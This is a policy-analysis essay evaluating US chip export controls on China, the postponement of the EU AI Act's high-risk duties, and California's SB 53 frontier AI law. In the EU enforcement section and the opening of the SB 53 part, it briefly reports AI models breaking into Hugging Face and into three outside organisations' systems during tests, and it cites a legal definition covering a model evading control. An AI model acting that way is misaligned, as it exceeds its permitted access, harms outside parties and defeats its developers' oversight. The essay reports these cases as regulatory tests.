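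Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the latest rule, which took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the company's best in 2022. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

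### Three aims that need different evidence

BIS (2026) gives the new rule the narrow purpose of stopping people from using rented computers to get around existing restrictions. Officials and analysts have described broader aims for the controls as a whole. CNAS said the 2022 rules targeted chips and supercomputers that underpin China's defence and surveillance technologies. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) likewise describes the rationale as military, although Chinese officials accuse the United States of trying to hobble their economy. CSIS says the Biden administration also saw the controls as a way to slow China's development of advanced AI and help keep the American lead.

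A third aim, gaining time to make AI safe, comes mainly from outside government. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, attributes this aim to Anthropic and its allies, who argue that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too.

The controls have more than one aim, and success at one can look like failure at another. To judge the military aim, an evaluator needs to know what the Chinese armed forces can do with AI, and national chip totals are a poor guide to that. If a military project needs 10,000 chips, halving the country's supply from 2 million to 1 million may not deprive it of any. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, included an annex on Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Ties between developers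 and the military are a reason for concern, but they don't show whether the controls have reduced what the military can do.

Testing whether the controls achieve the second aim requires comparing the two countries' best models. The third requires evidence that American companies or officials are more cautious because they have a lead. But caution reduces the lead, so a country that was using its lead to work on safety would seem to be losing the race.

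### From fewer sales to a useful lead

The theory of change behind the controls has seven links:

1. Legal sales of advanced chips to China fall.
2. Few restricted chips reach China in other ways.
3. Chinese companies cannot rent much restricted computing power abroad.
4. China cannot make up the difference with its own chips.
5. China's total computing power therefore lags.
6. Chinese models lag as a result.
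7. The United States uses its lead for the purpose that justified the controls.

**Legal sales.** Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, though he wanted looser rules and so had a reason to stress the loss. The US government later allowed sales of the H200, but they have since stopped. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported in November 2026 that the halt was forcing some Chinese companies to revise their plans. There is no good public figure for how many H200s reached China before sales stopped, but BIS could publish one because it issues the licences.

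The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Most of the data behind this figure is available only to the firm's subscribers, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents some public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Legal trade through a third country can also produce a gap like this, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sent them.

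The prices are better evidence, because some of these servers have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues say is far too high for ordinary machines. They put the value of the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The trade category includes ordinary servers, so they had to infer this figure. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives a similar figure of $10 billion and reports that Huang told Congress in December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. That could be true even if the chips reached China, because a customer can break the rules after a lawful sale.

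The Russian article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, October 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese users had remote access to foreign computing power equal to 1 million H100s. Its forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 predates the new US rule on remote access. *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that BIS did not say how much renting of computing power the rule was meant to stop. Without an official starting figure, the rule's effect will be hard to measure.

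**Domestic production.** Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip has about one-seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. From these figures, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. The main obstacle is that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the lithography machines that print the densest chips, and China probably won't have its own until after 2030.

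These figures understate China's domestic production because Huawei is not the country's only chip designer. Depending on the model, 1.5 million Huawei chips have as much computing power as about 0.75 to 1.1 million H100s. Chinese companies may therefore be renting about as much computing power abroad as Huawei makes in a year.

**Total computing power.** Epoch's most detailed study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated how much heat it could remove. From this they worked out that the computers in four buildings could use 286 megawatts of power. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably in the three buildings already running.

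The result for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Counting only the uncertainty in Horinger's figure, the share could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent.

Horinger is probably one of China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. But a country could have a lot of computing power spread across many smaller sites, and satellite images cannot show which chips are in a building. Nationally, the United States has roughly seven times as much capacity as China, according to Dan Wang in *America and China*, from the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. Rhodium Group's estimates, which cover all the computing power available to Chinese firms, are similar.

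Wang puts American AI companies' lead in models at six to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a technology commentator's newsletter, describes the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says the gap could be as much as nine months.

An evaluator can measure the gap between American and Chinese models by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score on a test. If an American model first scored 60 in January and a Chinese model first did so in August, the lag is seven months. The measured lag depends on the test, and comparisons of public models miss the stronger models that American companies have not released. The gap in capability can also change while the lag in months stays the same. If progress doubles in speed,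 a seven-month lag represents twice the difference in capability.

The lag in models is surprisingly small compared with the lag in computing power. If the computing power behind the best models tripled every year, and computing power alone determined the lag, a country with one-seventh as much would be about 21 months behind.

Almost nobody has measured the last link, which is how the lead gets used. OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 used eleven days of a lead of many months over China, and no public evidence shows that this lead made the pause possible.

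### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 set off a year's worth of policy argument at once, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). People on every side could cite the model as evidence because a small gap between Chinese and American models fits at least three explanations: the controls may not matter because Chinese developers can do without the best chips, they may matter but have leaked, or they may be working with a delay.

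The small gap does little to separate these explanations. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely, and gives a small gap a probability of 0.8 if the controls do not matter, 0.8 if they leaked and 0.6 if they work with a delay. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each of the first two explanations rises from 33 to 36 percent, and that of the third falls to 27 percent. Researchers who use process tracing call such weak evidence a "straw in the wind". The explanations differ much more in their other predictions.

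| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The controls do not matter | Chinese developers make little effort to get American chips, and the gap stays the same when access tightens | Mostly against: they rent and import a great deal |
| The controls leaked | China has a lot of restricted computing power, or copies American models, and the gap grows when this stops | For the first part; too early to test the second |
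| The controls work with a delay | The gap in computing power grows first and the gap in models follows | Some support, but much of it is forecasts |

The first explanation failed a test close to a hoop test. If chips made no difference, Chinese companies would be unlikely to rent the equivalent of a million H100s abroad. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also reports that constraints on the industry have helped push Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress, which suggests that the shortage changes what they do. This evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version of the explanation, in which a shortage could hurt China's AI business without making its best models much worse. Companies need chips to serve their customers as well as to train models, and one of the Chinese analysts quoted by Tao says the H200's main strength is running existing models.

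Leakage is the explanation with the most evidence. Parekh writes that Chinese companies have relied on smuggled American chips, rented American chips, and the outputs of American models. Using those outputs to train another model is called *distillation*. The national figures also fit this explanation. Huawei makes about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, yet China has about one-seventh as much as the United States. These ratios measure different things, and other Chinese chipmakers account for part of the difference, but much of the rest probably comes from foreign chips.

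Some of those chips arrived legally, either before BIS closed the gap in the 2022 rules or under later licences, and others arrived illegally. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and with six other organisations in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. If those reports are right, part of the leak was simply an implementation failure.

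The House committee's report finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, the extraction of capabilities from American models. The committee wants tougher measures, and outsiders cannot fully check its claim because some of the evidence is in a classified annex. If the claim is true, Chinese developers could stay close behind with far less computing power, so stricter enforcement of the chip rules would achieve less than their supporters hope. The theory would then fail at the sixth link even if the first five held.

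The argument for a delay is that chips take a long time to affect models. A company has to buy the chips, install them and train a model before anyone sees the result, and Epoch allows four months between sale and installation alone. Chips that Chinese companies bought in 2023 also still work. According to Tao, CNBC reported that tighter access to chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027, and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert, said it "could persist for quite some time". Xiang's statement is more believable because a Chinese state newspaper has little reason to print it. But he blamed the cost of building large groups of chips and did not credit the controls.

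Supporters of the delay explanation could also use it to excuse any disappointing result, so they should name a date by which they expect an effect. They can accept that the controls leaked, because leaks are one possible cause of delay. The best current interpretation is that the controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but that leaks, legal sales and distillation have kept most of the effect from showing in Chinese models. The least likely of the three explanations is that chips do not matter at all.

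The November rule offers a test of whether leakage through renting explains the small gap. If it does, the gap should grow within a year or so of the February deadline. If renting collapses and the gap stays the same, the view that chips matter little will be much more plausible. But Parekh and Ahmed both report that American companies are trying to stop distillation at the same time, so a wider gap could have either cause. To separate the two causes, an evaluator could compare Chinese developers with each other. The loss of rented chips should slow the developers that relied on them most more than those that train on Huawei's, while a crackdown on distillation should affect both groups.

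### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics say the controls have built up the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. In September 2022, a month before the first rules, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) had already warned that overly broad limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American companies and might do little damage to Chinese innovation.

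Export controls could plausibly strengthen China's toolmakers. Chinese chipmakers that can't buy the best foreign tools have more reason to try worse local ones, which gives local toolmakers customers, money and practice. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) cites an analysis that found China's chip-equipment industry had become more mature than seemed plausible a few years earlier. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that reached a similar conclusion. Khalid also reports that Huawei is building plants in Shenzhen and aims to produce fairly advanced chips there commercially as early as 2026.

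In the early 2000s the United States tried to limit China's access to high-performance computer chips, and Commerce Department officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind". According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, one result was that China tried harder to build its own industry. A review of strategic trade controls by CISSM (2023), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that earlier attempts to deny technology slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and also encouraged them to develop their own.

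Other evidence is weaker than it looks. According to Tao, SMIC's monthly capacity grew about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, from 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers, but this covers all of SMIC's chips, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Statements from China are also hard to use as evidence. Global Times quotes analysts who say that restrictions will speed up the move to domestic chips, but the Chinese government has an interest in persuading Washington of this. China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the November rule. The government would have less reason to object if it thought the restrictions were helping China, though it might still object on principle.

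Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei remains far behind and that the controls also restrict the lithography machines it lacks. They also doubt the argument that selling chips would have held China back. Emily Harding of CSIS says some policymakers felt misled by that argument after Chinese companies obtained and copied leading technology (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026).

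Neither side can observe what would have happened without the controls. In 2014, eight years before the first rules, China set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking, so some of the growth in its chip industry since 2022 would have happened anyway. If the controls caused the growth, Chinese toolmakers should have improved more in the kinds of equipment that the United States restricted than in the kinds it still allowed. The dates of chipmakers' orders would also help, because a chipmaker that switched to a local supplier in 2021 was not reacting to a rule from 2022.

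Even if the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, as critics say, they may still have reduced China's computing power. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 10, and that with controls it imports 25 and makes 20. The controls would then have doubled domestic production but cut the total from 110 units to 45. They would increase China's computing power only if domestic production grew by more than imports fell.

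Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough check of when that might happen. Rhodium estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the tighter one, the US government stops most smuggling and renting and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Gap in 2030 | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
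|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

In both columns, tighter controls leave a bigger gap. But critics claim that the policy determines which column applies. If loosening kept Chinese chipmaking slow and tightening made it fast, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy, so tighter controls would not have widened it by then. This is an extreme version of the claim, since Chinese chipmaking would probably grow to some extent under both policies. The tighter policy would still give a larger gap in 2027, of 12 times rather than 7. Much therefore depends on whether the next two years matter more than the years after 2030.

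### The same evidence, three policies

CSIS has published several views on the controls. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with investment in American innovation. Harding wants closer scrutiny of chip exports. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that governments used to adjust controls only for security reasons, not as leverage in negotiations. This warning applies to deals over chips such as the H200, because companies have little reason to plan around a control that officials may soon trade away.

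Rhodium Group, which does not side fully with either camp, says that any coherent policy, strict or loose, must prevent smuggling and unregulated renting. It expects Washington to end up somewhere in the middle. Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* that the United States should export computing power widely, but not to China. Huang and his supporters say that tighter controls would only hasten China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

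These people mostly accept the same facts, and each fact can support any of three policies.

| Evidence | Argument for tightening | Argument for loosening | Argument for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted chips reach China | Enforce the rules and close the gaps | Let American companies sell or rent openly, so that they can see who uses the chips | The rules are unenforceable |
| Chinese models are months behind | The lead is small and needs protecting | Strict rules have gained little, so revenue and influence matter more | The controls have failed |
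| Huawei is far behind Nvidia | The controls work, so keep them | Sell chips now, before Huawei can replace them | Huawei will catch up, and the controls give it a reason to hurry |

The case for ending the controls requires the strongest conclusions from this evidence. Leaks show that enforcement has been poor, but not that better enforcement is impossible. The small gap between American and Chinese models would be strong evidence against the controls only if there had been few leaks. Supporters of tighter controls can treat every bad result as a reason for more enforcement, so they should say what result would change their minds, such as a gap that has not grown a year after chip renting and smuggling have fallen sharply.

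Part of the dispute is about the future of AI, so more data will not settle all of it. According to Rhodium Group, the main question is whether AI that can build its own successors will give the leading country a decisive advantage or will have gradual effects. A 12-fold gap in 2027 could matter more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2032 if a decisive advantage is coming soon, but the stronger industry may matter more if the effects are gradual.

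A fair test in 2027 still needs figures that BIS is in the best position to collect. Before the February deadline, it could require data centres to report how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies, and publish the total. At the end of 2027, it could require the same reports and publish the new total, along with the number of licensed H200s that reached China. If the total had hardly fallen, a small gap between the models would not be evidence for or against the theory behind the controls.

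## The European Union's AI Act and its postponed duties

In July 2026 the European Union postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, days before the first were due to start. Nobody had yet had to follow these duties, so there was no data on their effects, whereas four years of American chip controls had produced data that both sides could debate. Legislators instead based their decision on evidence about whether companies and authorities were ready.

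### Duties for uses and duties for models

The Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and most of its other requirements fall into two sets.

The high-risk duties depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Annex III of the Act lists these uses. A second high-risk group, under Annex I, covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their data, document how the system works and let humans oversee it. They must show that a system meets these requirements before they sell it, and report serious incidents afterwards.

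The duties for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the model for. According to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025), the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls *systemic risk*, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

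One product can be subject to both sets of duties. If a company builds a loan-scoring system on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is responsible for the model and the company for the scoring.

The table shows the timetable as it stands in December 2026.

| Date | What begins | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Unchanged |
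| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and rules on disclosing AI-made content | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 |

### How the postponement came about

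The European Commission proposed the change in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the duties would have started 6 months (for uses) or 12 months (for products) after the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready. If it never decided this, they would have started on the two dates now in the table. Parliament and the member states' governments kept the dates and dropped the link to readiness. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the governments did on 29 June. The text took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

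That text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives three main reasons for the delay: late standards, late authorities and higher costs.

A *harmonised standard* explains in technical detail how to meet a legal requirement, and authorities presume that a company following one complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the others are still in development.

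Each EU country had to name a single point of contact for enforcement by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission that they had done so, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers, as reported by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The Regulation states, without giving a figure, that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and that keeping the August date risked a significant further increase in costs.

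Critics objected to the postponement for opposite reasons. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that it weakened the Act, encouraged industry lobbying and bypassed the Act's existing review process in Article 112. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the Act overregulated high-risk systems, and complained that the changes were mostly cosmetic and had only given the EU more time. According to a Mondaq chronology, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but wanted stronger safeguards for fundamental rights.

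EDRi's point about procedure is only partly convincing. The general review under Article 112 is not due until 2029, three years after the duties would have started, so waiting for it would have meant letting the duties begin without adequate preparation. But the Commission could have carried out a fuller evaluation early.

### What unreadiness can justify

The evidence on standards is strong because the deadlines were public and anyone can check whether a standard exists. Companies could have complied without standards by interpreting the Act's general wording themselves, but that would have cost more and left them unsure whether an authority would agree.

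The shortage of enforcement authorities also supports a delay. New York's hiring law showed that weak enforcement can leave a law's theory untested. If the European duties had started before most enforcers were in place, a reviewer in 2028 could easily have mistaken a failure of implementation for a failure of the law's theory.

The evidence on costs is weaker because it came partly from consultations in which companies had a reason to stress the burden. It could still justify simplification, such as the shorter documentation form that smaller companies can use under the Regulation.

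However, none of this evidence shows whether the duties protect anyone, because a company can be unready for a rule whether or not the rule is any good. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the postponement as evidence about the duties' value in a later debate about repealing them.

The legislators said they wanted to ease compliance without reducing the protection that the Act seeks to provide. They may achieve that from December 2027. Until then, anyone rejected by a faulty hiring system goes without whatever protection the postponed duties would have given, and the Regulation contains no estimate of that loss.

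The change to the AI literacy duty is harder to defend. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Regulation requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. Its stated reasons are that strict obligations did not suit every company and that the duty created extra work, particularly for smaller ones. Unlike the high-risk duties, this one had been in force for well over a year, so someone could have checked whether trained staff made fewer mistakes with AI, but the Regulation cites no such evidence.

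The same legislators used evidence of harm when they had it. They added the ban on AI "nudification" apps because people were already using such tools widely, and the victims and images were easy to identify. Harm from a lender's faulty scoring system is much harder to see, because rejected applicants rarely learn what the system got wrong.

Delaying the duties because the standards were late also creates a bad incentive, since companies that don't want the duties would benefit if the standards were late again. The new fixed dates are meant to prevent this, but the previous dates were fixed too. Legislators could make the new dates more believable by saying now what will happen if standards are still missing in mid-2027. For example, they could start the duties on time but promise not to fine companies that made a documented, reasonable attempt to comply.

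### Why costs arrive before benefits

In most reviews of a new rule, the costs are easier to measure than the benefits. Companies start paying to comply before a duty applies, and they record what they spend. The benefits come later and are spread across people, most of whom never know they received them.

Suppose a duty costs companies €100 million to prepare for and €20 million a year to follow. It prevents €60 million of harm a year, but only from the third year, because older systems are exempt and take time to disappear. The running totals would be:

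| Years since the duty began | Total cost (€ million) | Harm prevented (€ million) | Balance (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 0 | −140 |
| 5 | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| 6 | 220 | 240 | +20 |
| 10 | 300 | 480 | +180 |

A reviewer after two years would see that the duty had cost €140 million and achieved nothing so far. The figures would be the same if the duty were never going to prevent any harm, so the reviewer couldn't use them to decide whether to keep it.

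The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a case where researchers can measure one side of a law's effects much better than the other. It took effect in May 2018 and limits what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run the law reduced both app use and the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

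This is impressive work on a loss that is usually hidden, since an app that nobody launches appears in no company's accounts. The attribution to the GDPR depends heavily on timing, so other changes in the store in those months could have contributed. The larger gap is that the study did not measure what privacy was worth to users, a question it expressly left open. Its figures count an app as a loss even if it closed because it could no longer profit from collecting people's data, which may be what the law's supporters wanted.

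Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) came closer to measuring a benefit in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. They tracked the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites worked with. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU, so fewer companies probably received those visitors' data. But the market for these services also became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

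By the end of 2018 both overall changes had disappeared. They lasted only among advertising companies, which regulators watched most closely, and this exception suggests that the effect depended on enforcement. A review in June 2018 would have overstated both the law's benefit and its downside. Even this study measured an intermediate outcome, the number of companies receiving data, rather than harm to the people the data described.

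Evaluators of the AI Act could repeat this pattern. It will be fairly easy to count the companies that leave the European market, but much harder to find the people whom a lender would have wrongly refused without the Act.

### What the built-in reviews will examine

Article 112 of the Act schedules a series of reviews, and the Regulation did not change their deadlines when it postponed the duties. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 112*. Its last two columns show how long the duties for Annex III uses will have applied by each deadline.

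| Deadline | What the Commission must examine | New timetable | Original timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | n/a | n/a |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether to add areas of high-risk use or strengthen supervision; whether the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, has enough power and money; how well voluntary codes of conduct work | 8 months | 24 months |
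| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency | 20 months | 36 months |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked in the first years | 44 months | 60 months |

The duties for products begin on the day the 2028 review is due, so the review cannot cover their results. It will also contain little about the results of the duties for Annex III uses, because the Commission must collect its data well before that date.

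The 2028 report must give specific attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the standards available, and the number of companies entering the market. The first three are mostly inputs and outputs. The fourth resembles what Janssen and colleagues measured, and is partly a sign of cost. Under Article 112, the Commission must also consider health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, but the article specifies no measure of them comparable to the number of new companies.

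Another rule reduces what the reviews can detect. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design, and providers can keep selling new copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The duties may therefore not yet cover many of the systems in use in 2029.

The exemption could also help evaluators, who could compare hiring systems first sold shortly before 2 December 2027 with those first sold shortly after, to see whether the later ones, which the law covers, make fewer unjustified rejections. But companies can choose their launch dates, and those with the weakest systems may hurry to beat the deadline. A surge of launches in November 2027 would suggest that the two groups differ for reasons other than the law.

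The delay also gives authorities a year to record how these systems perform without the duties. They could ask a random sample of employers and lenders how often people challenge an automated decision and how often a human then reverses it. They could also test some of the systems with made-up applicants. If nobody does this before December 2027, the 2029 review will have cost figures but no baseline for harm.

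### What the duties for general-purpose models have produced

Legislators left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, so there is already something to observe.

The first sign is the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties that the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories that August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

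A signature shows that a company was willing to commit itself publicly, but it is little evidence of what the company did afterwards. Several signatories already had safety frameworks. Meta's refusal to sign does not show that it breaks the law, because the duties bind it anyway and it can comply in another way. Following the code does not bring the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for these models.

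The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code of practice on labelling AI-made content, a figure easily confused with the one above.

Published documents are the second sign. Outsiders can check whether a provider has published a summary of its training data, and whether the summary is detailed enough for a book publisher, for example, to tell if its books are likely to be in the data. A missing summary doesn't necessarily mean the provider has broken the rules, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the other documentation goes only to authorities or to companies that build on the model. Even a new public safety document may have little to do with the EU's rules, since California's SB 53 now also requires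 large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

Enforcement is the third sign, and it began quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training.

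In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. They concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

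The requests show that the Office is doing its job, which New York's agency could not show after two years. But they are outputs, whereas an effect would be a change that a company made because of a request, for example to how it isolates models during tests. Such an effect will be hard to establish because OpenAI and Anthropic were also under pressure from elsewhere.

The Office's reach and capacity are also uncertain. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far its powers extend in cases like these. One likely difficulty is that the duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, while these incidents happened during the companies' own tests. In 2026, before the Office gained its full powers, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The July Regulation gives the Office more systems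 to supervise and provides that it should have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

The next serious incident will be a clearer test. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office. After the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. The Office could not yet punish anyone for that. The reporting duty will fail a hoop test if the Office again learns of a reportable incident this way. If the company tells the Office first, the duty will pass, and evaluators can then ask what the Office did with the warning.

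## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

California also requires AI companies to report serious incidents. Its law was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report. This was a poor start for a law meant mainly to supply evidence, although much of that evidence is still confidential and the first public summary is not due until 2027.

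### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. SB 53 covers *frontier developers*, defined as anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

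| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All developers; large ones must also summarise their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' part in them | By the day of release |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
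| Report critical safety incidents | All developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Protect certain whistleblowers from retaliation | All developers; large ones must also provide an anonymous channel | Always; monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel |

SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

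The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use. Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

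The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer outside the group who notices that managers hid an incident would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

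### Trust but verify

The law takes its "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains how this works in SB 53. Companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management. It also trusts them to disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check what the companies say.

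Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, since it should produce information for later policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the same strategy of starting with transparency and building the evidence for future regulation. A reviewer in the first few years should therefore ask whether companies produce useful evidence, whether anyone checks it, and whether policymakers use it, because it is too soon to tell whether the law has prevented a catastrophe.

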